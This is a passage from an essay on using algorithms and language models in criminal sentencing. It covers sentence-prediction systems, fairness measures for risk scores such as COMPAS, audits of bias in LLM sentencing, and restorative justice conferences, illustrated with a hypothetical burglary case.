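Judges with this much freedom give different sentences. Ryberg cites figures from Nebraska in which, over four years, one federal judge gave drug offenders twice as many months in prison as a colleague did in similar cases.

The legal theorist Vincent Chiao proposed in 2018 that courts use machine learning to reduce such differences. As Ryberg describes the proposal, the court first collects the relevant facts and sentences from many decided cases. A judge with a new case enters its facts, and the program predicts the sentence that she and her colleagues would typically give. The judge may depart from the prediction, should ignore it in very unusual cases, and must give reasons for the sentence either way. Her decision then goes into the collection.

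Like any program that learns from past sentences, this one would copy the judges' mistakes and biases. The last step could also make the program's own mistakes look like the settled view of the judiciary, because if judges mostly follow its predictions, the new cases in the collection will increasingly reflect its advice.

*Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how accurate such predictions are. The study used 82,138 Chinese criminal cases, four fifths for training and a tenth for the final test, plus a second test set of 1,698 cases from another collection. Its program is a fairly small language model that reads a description of the facts and lists the factors that bear on the sentence. When it lacks a rule, it can search 51,784 statutes, about 1,200 law books, more than ten million earlier judgments and 200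 official sentencing guidelines. It then predicts a prison term.

Chen and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program produces many answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The score for each answer was

R = 0.8 × O + 0.2 × P

O is 1 if the predicted term falls in the same band as the court's sentence and 0 otherwise. There are ten bands, such as six to nine months. P is a mark between 0 and 1 that a larger language model gives to the list of factors. The training mostly rewards agreement with the court, since an answer with a mark of 0.7 scores 0.94 in the right band and 0.14 in the wrong one.

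In one example, a man named Deng cheated a buyer out of 50,000 yuan by pretending to own some timber. National law sets a sentence of up to three years when the amount is "large" and three to ten years when it is "huge", but only Hunan province's guidance shows that 50,000 yuan counts as huge. Deng had confessed, repaid the money and obtained the victim's forgiveness, and the court gave him three years. The program found the Hunan threshold and predicted three years. An earlier system missed it and suggested one to two years.

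Across all test cases, the program chose the right band 46.18 per cent of the time on the main collection and 44.29 per cent on the unfamiliar one. A much older method that looks only at which words occur in the description scored 42.05 and 33.16 per cent, so the program's advantage was larger on the unfamiliar collection.

These percentages are hard to interpret as a measure of error because a prediction that misses the band by a week counts the same as one that misses it by eight years. Some of the errors may also come from inconsistent sentencing. If courts faced with identical files gave six to nine months in 60 per cent of cases and nine to twelve months in the rest, no program could be right more than 60 per cent of the time.

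The choice of cases also limits the system. Chen and colleagues left out defendants with several charges and those who received a death sentence, a life sentence or no prison term. Because the program had no cases without a prison term to learn from, it would have little basis for suggesting that Mara stay at home with her brother.

Bagaric and Wolf would go further than Chiao and let a computer determine the sentence. They argue that sentencing suits computers better than most of a judge's work. Its aims are well established, many penalties already follow from a calculation, and by that stage the court has settled the facts, so nobody has to decide which witness to believe. Their last reason is too optimistic. Mara's confession settles that she broke in, but someone still has to judge how far the threat from Nico's brother excuses him.

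Bagaric and Wolf are also severe critics of the existing sentencing grids, which they see as a key cause of mass imprisonment in the United States. They cite a 2012 report that the average American prison term had grown by 36 per cent since 1990. Courts can lengthen sentences like this without changing the ranking of crimes. Bagaric and Wolf hope that the move to computers would prompt lawmakers to reconsider what sentences are for and make them proportionate. They concede that it might not, and a computer would apply a harsh scale as consistently as a fair one.

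### Uniform sentences at the wrong level

Ryberg's objection to Chiao starts from this possibility. Most people who complain that judges differ say that the differences are unfair, and retributivists explain the unfairness in terms of proportionality. But a full theory of proportionality also includes the right amount of punishment, and retributivists widely believe that courts now punish much too severely. If they are right, a program that moves sentences towards the judges' average moves them towards a level that is much too severe.

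Suppose five burglars did what Mara did and all deserve six months. Without the program, five judges give them sentences that average twelve months. With it, the sentences are closer together but still average twelve months.

| | Sentences in months | Average distance from six | Average squared distance from six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the program | 6, 9, 12, 15, 18 | 6 | 54 |
| With the program | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 6 | 38 |

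The program does not change how far the burglars' sentences are, on average, from what they deserve. It helps the burglar who would have got 18 months, but it adds four months to the sentence of the only one who would have got what she deserved. Ryberg concludes that greater uniformity is not clearly an improvement.

One reply, based on the last column of the table, is that the program does some good if large errors are disproportionately bad, as on Kagan's curved slopes. The average squared distance from the deserved sentence is the variance of the sentences plus the square of the gap between their average and the deserved sentence. Here that is 18 + 36 without the program and 2 + 36 with it. Ryberg mentions the idea that each extra day of undeserved prison is worse than the one before, but he finds it hard to defend and knows of nobody who has tried. It does not seem so strange that a fourth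 undeserved year should be worse than a first. Even so, the program reduces only the variance and leaves the squared gap at 36.

Ryberg's argument also works only if the judges are so harsh that hardly any of them go below the deserved sentence. If the burglars deserved ten months, some of the original sentences would be too short and others too long, and the program would cut the average gap between the actual and deserved sentences from 4 months to 2.

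A more familiar reply is that treating like cases alike is valuable in itself. Ryberg answers that it cannot always come first. If a court has wrongly given one petty thief 20 years, that is no reason to give the next one the same sentence. Giving people the sentence they deserve cannot always come first either, because then a reform that brought the average sentence one day closer to what people deserve would be justified however much it increased disparity. The two have to be weighed against each other, and nobody has worked out how. The political theorist Göran Duus-Otterström, one of the few to have tried, counts this among the "vexing problems facing retributivist thought".

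This answer is weaker than it looks in Ryberg's own case. The sentences in both rows of the table differ from the deserved sentence by the same average amount, so if equal treatment has any value, the program is better and nobody needs exact weights. Weighing becomes unavoidable when a program also changes the average, as real ones may well do.

Others might defend uniformity by its effects, since visible disparity can make people lose respect for the courts. Ryberg thinks this has to be shown case by case. The public may never notice differences that follow no pattern, and a court concerned with consequences might have good reasons to sentence two equally guilty burglars differently, for instance if one is more dangerous.

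The obvious remedy is to train the program on the sentences judges should have given, but somebody would have to work these out for thousands of cases. Ryberg also doubts that any country would accept the result if it differed greatly from the sentences its legislature had chosen. Courts therefore have to choose between a usable program that copies the present level of punishment and a just one that countries would probably reject.

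As a possible compromise, a court could keep the pattern the program has learnt and change the level, for example by halving every prediction. In the table, the five burglars would then get between 5 and 7 months, and the average distance from six months would fall to 0.6 months. But this works only if judges are too harsh by the same factor for every crime. Someone also has to choose the factor, and past cases contain no information about what it should be.

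### Scoring a program without correct answers

Ryberg (2024) writes in *Criminal Justice and Artificial Intelligence* that Malaysia already uses software that recommends sentences for serious crimes. He asks how anyone could tell which of two such programs is better, assuming that both are unbiased, transparent and cheap.

Chen and colleagues score their program by how often it agrees with the court. This is a reasonable way to test predictions, but using it to test justice assumes that the judges are never wrong. If a prejudiced judge gives a man eight months where an unprejudiced one would give six, a program that recommends eight scores higher, but one that recommends six is the better program. In medicine, a later biopsy can show that software was right about a tumour that the radiologist missed, but no comparable test can show what sentence an offender deserved.

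A better test would score programs by how closely their sentences match the best ethical theory of punishment. Ryberg accepts this test in principle but thinks nobody can apply it. Philosophers disagree about which theory is best, and the leading theories do not give precise enough answers. Consequentialists would need evidence about whether a six-month or a seven-month sentence prevents more harm, and they rarely have it. Retributivists have written a great deal about ordinal proportionality but very little about how much punishment a given crime deserves.

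Many theorists agree that courts punish too much, which is a reason to prefer the more lenient of two programs, but only while both are too harsh. Without that limit, the rule would favour a program that never punished anyone. It also fails when neither program is more lenient for every offender. In an example of Ryberg's, one program gives three offenders 3, 6 and 8 months and the other gives them 4, 3 and 9, and all six sentences are too long. The second imposes less prison in total, 16 months against 17, but the first is closer to what two of the three offenders deserve. Retributivists have no agreed way to decide between them. Ryberg expects real choices to look like this, because courts will only consider programs that stay close to current practice.

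His argument complicates some sensible advice. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends that courts never use an opaque program when a transparent one performs equally well, but nobody has defined good performance for sentencing. The philosopher Frej Thomsen wants people to write the rules by hand so that the program does not reproduce unjust sentences from old cases. Those people would then have to choose the amounts of punishment themselves, as the Sentencing Commission does.

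A defender of sentencing programs can reply that nobody can score human judges against a correct sentence either, yet they sentence people every day. That is true, but it shows only that programs need not be worse than judges. A better reply is that when two programs differ by a few weeks and no theory determines which is right, the choice between them matters less, and a court can reasonably decide on other grounds, such as which program produces better explanations of its results.

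A tester could also find some mistakes without an agreed amount of punishment. They could run Mara's file once with the laptop valued at $600 and once at $6,000, with everything else the same. If the larger theft gets the shorter sentence, the program has a mistake. They could check that robbery never gets a shorter sentence than shoplifting and that the same file always gets the same sentence. But a program could pass all these checks whether it used scale A, which gives Mara three months, or scale B, which gives her eight years.

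## Treating like cases alike

A court can treat all burglars alike and still punish every one of them far too severely, as a program that copied harsh judges would. But a burglar who gets a longer sentence than someone who did the same thing may also have a complaint about the difference, whatever the two of them deserve.

### Which similarities count

No two cases are alike in every respect. In *Iudicium ex Machinae*, Thomsen (2020) points out that each case has infinitely many properties, including the temperature in Marrakesh at the time of the offence, and that we need a theory of just sentencing to identify the few that matter.

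Theories of punishment disagree about which cases are alike. Suppose Mara and Ines commit identical burglaries, for the same reasons and with the same record, but Mara is younger and Ines is 45, an age at which people seldom burgle again. To a retributivist the two cases are alike, so Mara and Ines should get the same sentence. To a consequentialist they may differ, because locking up Mara would prevent more crime. Nobody can test whether a program treats like cases alike without first deciding which view to use.

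Under the hand-written rules that Thomsen recommends, only the features chosen by the people who write the rules can affect the sentence. But if earlier convictions count and the police have arrested one group more often, its members will still get longer sentences. Thomsen answers that this difference comes from the theory of punishment, and that a human judge applying the same theory would produce it too. That is a good reply to someone who prefers human judges, but it doesn't make the difference just. Thomsen also mentions giving lighter sentences to members of a disadvantaged minority. A retributivist could accept this only if the disadvantage made a person less culpable, since otherwise two equally guilty burglars would get different sentences.

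### Error rates and base rates

Most of the mathematics of fairness in criminal justice is about whether risk scores, which estimate how likely a person is to offend again, treat two groups equally. Whether risk is a good reason for a longer sentence is a separate question.

Suppose a score labels each burglar in Mara's town high-risk or low-risk, and researchers later find out who offended again. They can then calculate:

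- the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of people who did not offend again whom the score had labelled high-risk
- the false negative rate (FNR), which is the share of people who did offend again whom the score had labelled low-risk
- the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of people with a high-risk label who did offend again

The base rate, p, is the share of a group who offend again. Suppose p is 0.5 on the east side of town and 0.3 on the west side, with 100 burglars on each side.

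| | East side | West side |
|---|---|---|
| Offend again | 50 | 30 |
| Offend again, labelled high-risk | 30 | 18 |
| Do not offend again | 50 | 70 |
| Do not offend again, labelled high-risk | 20 | 12 |
| False negative rate | 20/50 = 40% | 12/30 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 30/50 = 60% | 18/30 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 20/50 = 40% | 12/70 = 17% |

Burglars labelled high-risk reoffend at the same rate on both sides of town, and the score misses the same proportion of repeat burglars on each side. But among burglars who will never offend again, those from the east side are more than twice as likely to get the high-risk label as those from the west side.

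Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that explains why. It can be derived by counting. Out of N people, pN offend again, and the score correctly labels pN × (1 − FNR) of them high-risk. These correct labels are a fraction PPV of all the high-risk labels, so the number of wrong ones is the number of correct ones times (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the wrong ones by the (1 − p)N people who do not offend again gives

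FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 1 × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6 = 0.40 for the east side and (0.3/0.7) × (0.4/0.6) × 0.6, or about 0.17, for the west side. If the base rates differ, a score with the same predictive value in both groups must have different false positive rates, different false negative rates, or both.

The town can choose which measure to give up. It could keep the predictive value at 60 per cent and lower the east side's false positive rate to 17 per cent, but the score would then miss about 37 of the 50 east-side burglars who offend again. Or it could raise the west side's false positive rate to 40 per cent, so that both error rates match the east side's. A high-risk label would then mean a 60 per cent chance of a new offence on the east side but only 39 per cent on the west side. Chouldechova thinks letting the predictive values differ may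 be best in at least some cases.

The difference affects sentences if judges use the risk label. Suppose a judge gives low-risk burglars the bottom of Mara's federal range, 15 months, and high-risk burglars the top, 21 months. Among people who will not offend again, the average sentence is longer on the east side by (21 − 15) × (0.40 − 0.17), or about 1.4 months. If the judge instead uses the label to decide between prison and no prison, people on the east side who will not offend again are 2.3 times as likely to go to prison.

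### The impossibility theorem

The conflict does not come from using only two labels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that give each person a probability. They consider three conditions:

1. The score is calibrated within each group, so that of the people in either group with a score of 0.3, for example, 30 per cent offend again.
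2. People who do not offend again have the same average score in both groups.
3. People who do offend again have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or if the score predicts perfectly, giving 0 to everyone who will not reoffend and 1 to everyone who will.

The town's numbers show how the proof works. Let x be the average score of the people who do not offend again and y the average score of those who do. The last two conditions make x and y the same on both sides of town. Calibration makes the scores on each side add up to the number of people there who offend again, so

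East side: 50x + 50y = 50

West side: 70x + 30y = 30

The first equation gives y = 1 − x. Substituting this into the second gives 40x = 0, so x is 0 and y is 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and many other values would also work. The court could even give everyone the same score, which would meet all three fairness conditions but wouldn't help tell people apart.

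Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies to a judge who estimates risks in her head as much as to a computer. But a badly designed score may have much larger gaps than the base rates require, so the theorem doesn't show that every unequal score is as fair as it could be. A court that does not insist on calibration can also equalize the two averages.

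### COMPAS and State v. Loomis

The research followed a public dispute over COMPAS, a risk tool that the company Northpointe designed to help prison and probation departments supervise offenders and plan treatment. It uses a person's criminal file and an interview to score them from one to ten on the risk of misconduct before trial, of any new offence and of a violent offence. Wisconsin's corrections department adopted it across the state in 2012, and judges there began to see the scores in presentence reports.

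Eric Loomis was one of the people they sentenced. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and using a car without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision, and imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he could not check the score because Northpointe kept its formula secret, that the score described a group instead of him, and that it took his sex into account.

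In May 2016, while the state's highest court was considering his case, *Machine Bias*, by the American news organization ProPublica, examined COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. It found that 61 per cent of the people whom COMPAS rated likely to reoffend were arrested again within two years. COMPAS made mistakes about black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but it made different kinds of mistakes. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have a high-risk label as white defendants who did not reoffend. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Eric Holder had worried as attorney general that such tools undermine "individualized and equal justice".

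Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp replied in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown COMPAS to be racially biased. They found that black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Northpointe replied that the tool's predictive value was also equal for both groups.

Each side could be right about the measure it chose. In the Broward County data on 6,150 black and white defendants, Chouldechova found base rates of reoffending of 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. With the predictive value and false negative rate from the burglary example, those base rates alone would give false positive rates of 42 and 26 per cent. Even after adjusting for age, sex, charge and number of earlier offences, she found that among defendants who did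 not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were still 1.72 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

The base rates are open to doubt because they count new arrests, not new offences. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that police solved only 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If half the burglars on each side of a town offend again, but police catch four fifths of these reoffenders on the east side and three fifths on the west, the recorded base rates will be 40 and 30 per cent, though the true rates are equal. A score could then pass every test against the records and still overstate the difference between the groups.

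The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) upheld the sentence that July. The court held that judges may consider a COMPAS score if it does not determine the sentence, and that reports containing one must warn them about four things:

- Northpointe keeps secret how it weighs the factors.
- Nobody had yet checked the tool against Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies suggest that it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
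- Somebody has to keep monitoring and adjusting it as populations change.

The court accepted COMPAS's use of sex as a factor because men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored the difference would misclassify both. It also accepted that COMPAS can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual. Corrections officials expect staff to disagree with the score in about 10 per cent of cases, and the court wanted judges to use the same discretion.

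This leaves the score's purpose unclear. According to the report on Loomis, risk scores were not meant to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. Yet the court allowed judges to use them to keep low-risk offenders out of prison and to assess whether someone can safely stay in the community. If two people are otherwise alike and only the low-risk one avoids prison, the other is in prison because of the score. A judge can have other reasons for a sentence besides the score, but she has no reason to look at it if it never changes her decision.

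*Loomis* allows courts to use risk scores at sentencing only under certain conditions, and it binds only Wisconsin's courts. By 2017, Pennsylvania and Virginia had statutes permitting such scores if the sentence stayed within accepted guidelines. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems meant to assist or influence judges' decisions as high-risk. These systems will have to meet requirements on transparency, accountability and human oversight, but the classification does not ban them or specify which measure of fairness they should satisfy.

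### Fairness measures and desert

These measures all group people by what they do after sentencing, so none of them reflects what people deserve, which depends on what they did before it.

Suppose Mara and every other burglar in town deserve six months, and the court gives twelve to those labeled high-risk. Kleinberg and colleagues say unequal scores are unfair because people who do not reoffend "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". A retributivist would add that the people who do reoffend have done nothing to warrant the six extra months either, since they have not yet committed the new burglary when they are sentenced. Equalizing the false positive rate would spread the undeserved months more evenly but would not remove any of them.

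A false negative may involve no injustice. If a burglar labelled low-risk serves his six months and then breaks into another flat, he has still served the sentence he deserved for the first burglary, and he now deserves another for the second.

Predictive value matters more to a negative retributivist. If the court uses forecasts to choose a sentence within the six-month limit, those forecasts should at least be accurate for both sides of town. But retributivists who also accept ordinal proportionality cannot let the court give one burglar three months and another six because of a forecast, even if the score has equal error rates and is perfectly calibrated.

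Statistical parity, which requires the same share of each group to get the high-risk label, is the measure closest to desert. Chouldechova sets it aside, finding it hard to justify when one group reoffends more often. If all 200 burglars are equally culpable for equally serious burglaries, they deserve the same sentence. If half of those on the east side get the longer sentence and only 30 per cent of those on the west side do, something other than desert must explain the difference. The argument does not extend to all offenders together, because crimes on one side of town may be more serious than those on the other.

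False positives do matter to retributivists when the court is deciding guilt, because a false positive is then the conviction of an innocent person. Chouldechova's equation applies here too, with p as the share of defendants who are guilty. Suppose 90 per cent of east-side defendants and 80 per cent of west-side defendants are guilty. On both sides, the court convicts 90 per cent of the guilty, and 98 per cent of the people it convicts are guilty. An innocent defendant from the east side then has a 17 per cent chance of undeserved punishment, more than twice the 7 per cent chance for one from the west side, even though convictions are equally reliable on both sides.

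A retributivist could also define an error rate for sentences, such as the share of each group who are punished more than they deserve. Calculating it would require knowing the deserved sentence in every case, which no court record contains.

### Testing language models by changing one fact

Running the same case file twice, changing only a fact that should not matter, can also reveal unequal treatment. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 language models this way, using 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments.

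The team's legal experts listed 65 characteristics, with 161 possible values in total, such as the defendant's sex, the victim's age, the level of the court and whether it broadcast the trial. For each value, the team changed only the relevant words in the judgment, which produced 177,100 versions. They excluded crimes in which the law makes a characteristic relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

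In the main test, Hu and colleagues set 15 models to give their least random answers. Changing one of these facts changed the answer in over 15 per cent of cases on average. Some of this may be noise, because a language model can answer the same question differently even at that setting. To separate bias from noise, they tested whether each characteristic pushed sentences consistently in one direction. With 96 comparisons per model and a significance threshold of 10 per cent, chance alone would produce about ten apparent effects in each model, so they looked for models with more than chance could explain. They found systematic bias in 14 of the 15.

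Many of the biases resembled those earlier research had found in human courts. Where the defendant's sex made a difference, women generally got shorter sentences, and where household registration did, people registered in rural areas tended to get longer ones. The models that came closest to the courts' real sentences were also more biased, as one would expect if they had learnt from biased courts. This makes agreement with past sentences an even worse measure of justice. Making the answers more random reduced the number of detectable biases, but probably only by hiding them, and a sentence that varies at random is no better for a defendant than one that varies with her sex.

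The models' sentences were also inaccurate in length, differing from the real ones by an average of 65 months, or 219 per cent. A sentence that is too short can be wrong by at most 100 per cent, so some of the models' sentences must have been far longer than the courts'. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason step by step before answering. Larger, more recent models may do better, although newer models in the sample were not noticeably less biased than older ones.

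Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models for two biases found in experiments on people. In the halo effect, prestige or another attractive quality influences an unrelated judgment. In the virtuous-victim effect, people rate someone as more moral because another person has wronged her. Liu wrote pairs of short cases that differed in one respect and averaged ten answers from each model.

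| Change to the case | Range across the models | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| A classmate breaks a student's iPad | Her moral rating rises by 0.5 to 1.9 points out of 9 | 0.5 points |
| A prestigious company, not an ordinary one, discriminates against staff | Damages are 1.6 to 3.1 times as high | 3 times |
| A doctor, not a receptionist, steals from patients | The sentence changes by between −0.3 and +1.1 years | +0.7 years |
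| An expert witness comes from Ohio State, not Yale | The likelihood of a death sentence rises by 0.1 to 0.6 points out of 10 | 1.5 points |

The models mostly showed weaker halo effects than people and a stronger virtuous-victim effect. If a model thinks better of Tom because Mara burgled him, it might also punish her more, but in that test Liu measured only how the models rated the victim. In another test, involving a sexual assault, people rated the victim lower if she had consented to intimacy earlier in the evening. Liu found no such penalty in the models, but the evidence is thin because only two models answered both versions, and one of them had already given the woman the highest possible rating when nobody assaulted her.

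The comparison is rough because most of the effects were tested with one pair of cases and the human figures come from other studies. The variation within a single model may be more worrying than the averages. One model's awards against a company ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

The example of the doctor also shows how hard it is to choose a fact that should not matter. Because patients trust doctors, a retributivist could reasonably think that a doctor who steals from them commits a worse wrong than a receptionist does, and that the doctor's longer sentence is therefore not a bias.

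The same problem arises in an audit of how language models sentence thefts much like Mara's. *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability in Theft Indictments* (Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka, 2025) tested two older models, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, by asking them to act as Polish judges. The prompts described a theft from a shop and varied the defendant's sex, the number of children (none to five), and the value of the stolen item (1,000 to 10,000 zloty). The study found statistically significant differences in sentencing, especially in how the models treated women with children.

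Struniawski and colleagues regard all three facts as irrelevant to the length of a sentence under Polish law. Most retributivists would agree about the defendant's sex. But those who think harm affects desert would expect a thief who takes 10,000 zloty to get a longer sentence than one who takes 1,000, and would fault a model that ignored the difference. A consequentialist would want the model to consider the children. If a program gave Mara a shorter sentence for her brother's sake, it would count as biased under this audit, even though a consequentialist might think the sentence just.

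## Repairing harm

Every method so far could produce a sentence for Mara without anyone speaking to Tom. In *Conflicts as Property*, the Norwegian criminologist Nils Christie (1977) considered this a basic fault of modern courts. He argued that a crime is a conflict belonging to the people involved, and that lawyers and other professionals steal it from them. Tom loses twice, first to Mara and then to the state, which takes over his case and at most calls him as a witness. His neighbours lose a chance to argue about how serious a burglary is and what should follow from it. Christie wanted local courts with as few professionals as possible, which would consider the victim's needs before punishment.

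If Christie is right, a program that worked from the case file would take the conflict from Mara and Tom, just as a lawyer does, even if it printed exactly the agreement they would have reached. Human organisers can do this too. Wood and Suzuki (2020), in *Are conflicts property?*, argue that restorative conferences in most English-speaking countries now show many of the faults that Christie saw in the courts.

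### Needs, obligations and shame

The first American programme to bring victims and offenders together opened in Elkhart, Indiana, in 1978, according to McCarty. Its director, Howard Zehr, became the best-known theorist of the restorative justice movement. In *The Little Book of Restorative Justice*, Zehr and Gohar (2003) write that a criminal court tries to establish which laws were broken, who broke them and what the offender deserves. They would ask instead whom the crime has hurt, what those people need, and who is obliged to put things right.

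The burglary hurt Tom, and perhaps also the neighbours who now worry about being burgled. Zehr and Gohar list four needs of victims that courts tend to neglect. Tom needs information, such as why Mara chose his flat. He needs to tell people what happened. He needs to regain some of the control the burglary took from him, and he needs restitution or some other sign that the wrong was not his fault. Mara is the first person obliged to meet these needs, but other people may have obligations too, including to her.

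These needs are easier to establish than Mara's culpability, because someone can ask Tom what he wants to know. His answer may change, and he may not know what he needs until he has met her. He would have some of these needs even if the police had never caught anyone, so a program that helped victims list their losses and find support would be useful in unsolved cases too.

In *Shame and Modernity*, the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite (1993) offers a reason why such a meeting might change Mara, based on a distinction between two kinds of shaming. Stigmatization makes her an outcast whom people see mainly as a criminal, and this can drive her towards others who think crime is normal. Reintegrative shaming condemns what she did while maintaining a relationship of respect with her, and ends with gestures that take her back. It lets offenders believe they are, in the words of Braithwaite's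 *Shame and Pride Management*, "good people who have done a bad act".

Braithwaite claims that societies where shaming is both strong and reintegrative have low crime rates, and points to modern Tokyo and Victorian cities. These comparisons are weak evidence, because these societies differ from others in many ways besides how they shame people. But his theory implies that a conference should include people whose opinion Mara cares about.

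A language model could probably learn to distinguish shaming that condemns an act ("you broke into Tom's home") from shaming that condemns a person ("you are a thief"). It could then warn a facilitator whose draft letter to Mara slipped from the first into the second. The model's own disapproval is unlikely to affect her as her aunt's would, because on Braithwaite's account the effect depends on the relationship. A high-risk label from a tool such as COMPAS may even stigmatize her, since it classes her as a kind of person and no ceremony removes it.

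### A conference between Mara and Tom

Suppose a facilitator offers Mara and Tom a conference. The facilitator first meets each of them alone. Mara has to accept some responsibility for the burglary, and either of them can refuse to go on. The facilitator checks that Tom would be safe and asks each of them what they hope for and whom they want to bring. Mara chooses her aunt and Tom chooses his sister. A computer can do much of the paperwork, such as listing Tom's losses and finding a date that suits everyone, but it cannot consent for either of them. It might also flag a threatening remark in Mara's interview, though the facilitator should not rely on it to do so, because a missed threat could put Tom in danger.

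At the meeting, Mara describes what she did. Tom describes coming home to a broken lock, and tells her whose watch it was. A program can transcribe or translate this. It could also write a convincing account of what a burglary is like for a victim, and Mara might learn from it. But Zehr and Gohar think victims often need to tell their own story, sometimes many times, and often to the person who harmed them. An account written by a program would not give Tom that opportunity.

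Tom then asks Mara whether she had been watching his flat, whether she noticed that the watch was old, and who bought it. A program could check her last answer against the buyer's records, but Mara may be the only person who knows the other two answers. A language model could produce a plausible explanation, but Tom would be worse off if he believed it and it was false.

They agree that Mara will pay Tom $50 a month for 18 months and spend three Saturdays repairing the building's front door and hallway while her aunt looks after her brother. A program can check whether Mara can afford the payments. If she earns $1,700 a month and spends $1,620 on rent, food and her brother, she has $80 left, which is enough for $50 but not $100. It can also compare the draft with earlier agreements and flag unusually harsh terms for the facilitator. Mara may apologise during the meeting and Tom may forgive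 her, but nobody should press him to.

Software for settling disputes between buyers and sellers would be a poor model for this step. Such software can treat the two sides as equals and look for a compromise, but splitting Tom's loss evenly would leave him $450 short. Zehr and Gohar dislike the word "mediation" because it suggests that the parties are equals who may share the blame, and the victim of a burglary does not want to be known as a "disputant".

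For the next 18 months, someone has to check that Mara keeps the agreement. This is the easiest step to automate, because a program can record her payments, remind her when one is due and alert the facilitator if she misses it. If she misses two because her brother is ill, the program can propose a new schedule, but Tom decides whether to wait longer for the money.

### Restitution

Mara may not owe Tom the full $900. If Tom's insurer has paid him $500 for the laptop, she owes $500 to the insurer and $400 to Tom. If she and Nico divide the whole debt in proportion to their responsibility, which the earlier example put at 1 and 0.4, she owes $900 × 1/1.4, or about $643, and he owes about $257.

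But if Nico has no money, Tom is $257 short. Many legal systems therefore let a victim claim the full amount from either wrongdoer and leave the two of them to settle their shares. This makes sense for repairing Tom's loss but not for punishment, because a court that added Nico's months to Mara's sentence would be punishing her for what he did. A program can apply either rule, but someone must specify whether the aim is repair or punishment.

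Neither calculation works for Tom's father's watch. A similar one costs $300, but an economist might instead look for the lowest price at which Tom would have sold the watch before the burglary. If that was $2,000, paying him $300 leaves him $1,700 short. But nobody can check the figure, and Tom has a reason to exaggerate it once Mara has to pay. He may also say truthfully that he would not have sold the watch at any price, which leaves no figure to use in the calculation.

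Zehr and Gohar think restitution is important to victims partly because it expresses that the offender takes responsibility and the victim is not to blame. Even partial restitution can express this, so they suggest that the amount may matter less than it seems. If they are right, Tom could get this acknowledgment from $50 that Mara earned but not from $900 that his insurer paid. A program that recorded only his balance would not record the acknowledgment.

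### A logic for broken duties

An agreement also has to specify what happens if Mara breaks it. Duties that arise when someone breaks another duty are surprisingly hard to write in formal logic. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed the difficulty in 1963 with a set of four statements like these:

1. Mara ought not to burgle Tom's flat.
2. It ought to be that if she does not burgle it, she does not pay him $900.
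3. If she does burgle it, she ought to pay him $900.
4. She burgles it.

All four statements seem true together. But in the standard logic of obligation, the first two imply that Mara ought not to pay Tom, and the last two imply that she ought to. A program that used this logic would derive a contradiction as soon as anyone did something wrong.

Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, deal with such cases by adding an operator, written ⊗. The formula A ⊗ B means that A is obligatory, and that if someone violates A, then B becomes obligatory and makes up for the violation. The duty to do B does not exist until the violation happens, so it never conflicts with the duty to do A. Longer chains work in the same way. Mara's agreement might include

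pay $50 by the 1st ⊗ pay $60 by the 15th ⊗ work five hours on the building

| What Mara does | Result |
|---|---|
| Pays $50 by the 1st | She has kept the agreement |
| Misses the 1st, pays $60 by the 15th | She has broken a duty and made up for it |
| Misses both dates, works five hours | She has broken two duties and made up for them |
| Does none of these | She has broken the agreement and not made up for it |

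This differs from giving Mara a choice. If the agreement read "pay $50 by the 1st or $60 by the 15th", paying on the 15th would not breach it. With ⊗, the late payment repairs a breach, but the breach still happened. The logic also has a rule that combines separate clauses into a single chain, such as one clause that covers a missed first payment and another that covers a missed second payment. A program can then look for breaches that have no remedy.

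The operator is defined so that B makes up for A. Somebody has to decide that five hours of work are enough, and the logic would equally allow five minutes. "Do not burgle Tom's flat ⊗ pay Tom $900" is a valid formula, and a program using it would mark the burglary as repaired on the day Mara paid the last instalment, even if she had never answered any of Tom's questions.

### What the trials measured

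Researchers have tested conferences in randomised trials. *Restorative Justice Conferencing (RJC) Using Face-to-Face Meetings of Offenders and Victims* (Strang, Sherman and colleagues, 2013), part of the Campbell series of systematic reviews, covers ten of them. *Are Restorative Justice Conferences Effective in Reducing Repeat Offending?* (Sherman, Strang and colleagues) reports that the team examined 519 studies to find these ten. The trials randomly assigned 1,880 offenders to have a conference or not, and the researchers compared how many convictions each group had over the next two years.

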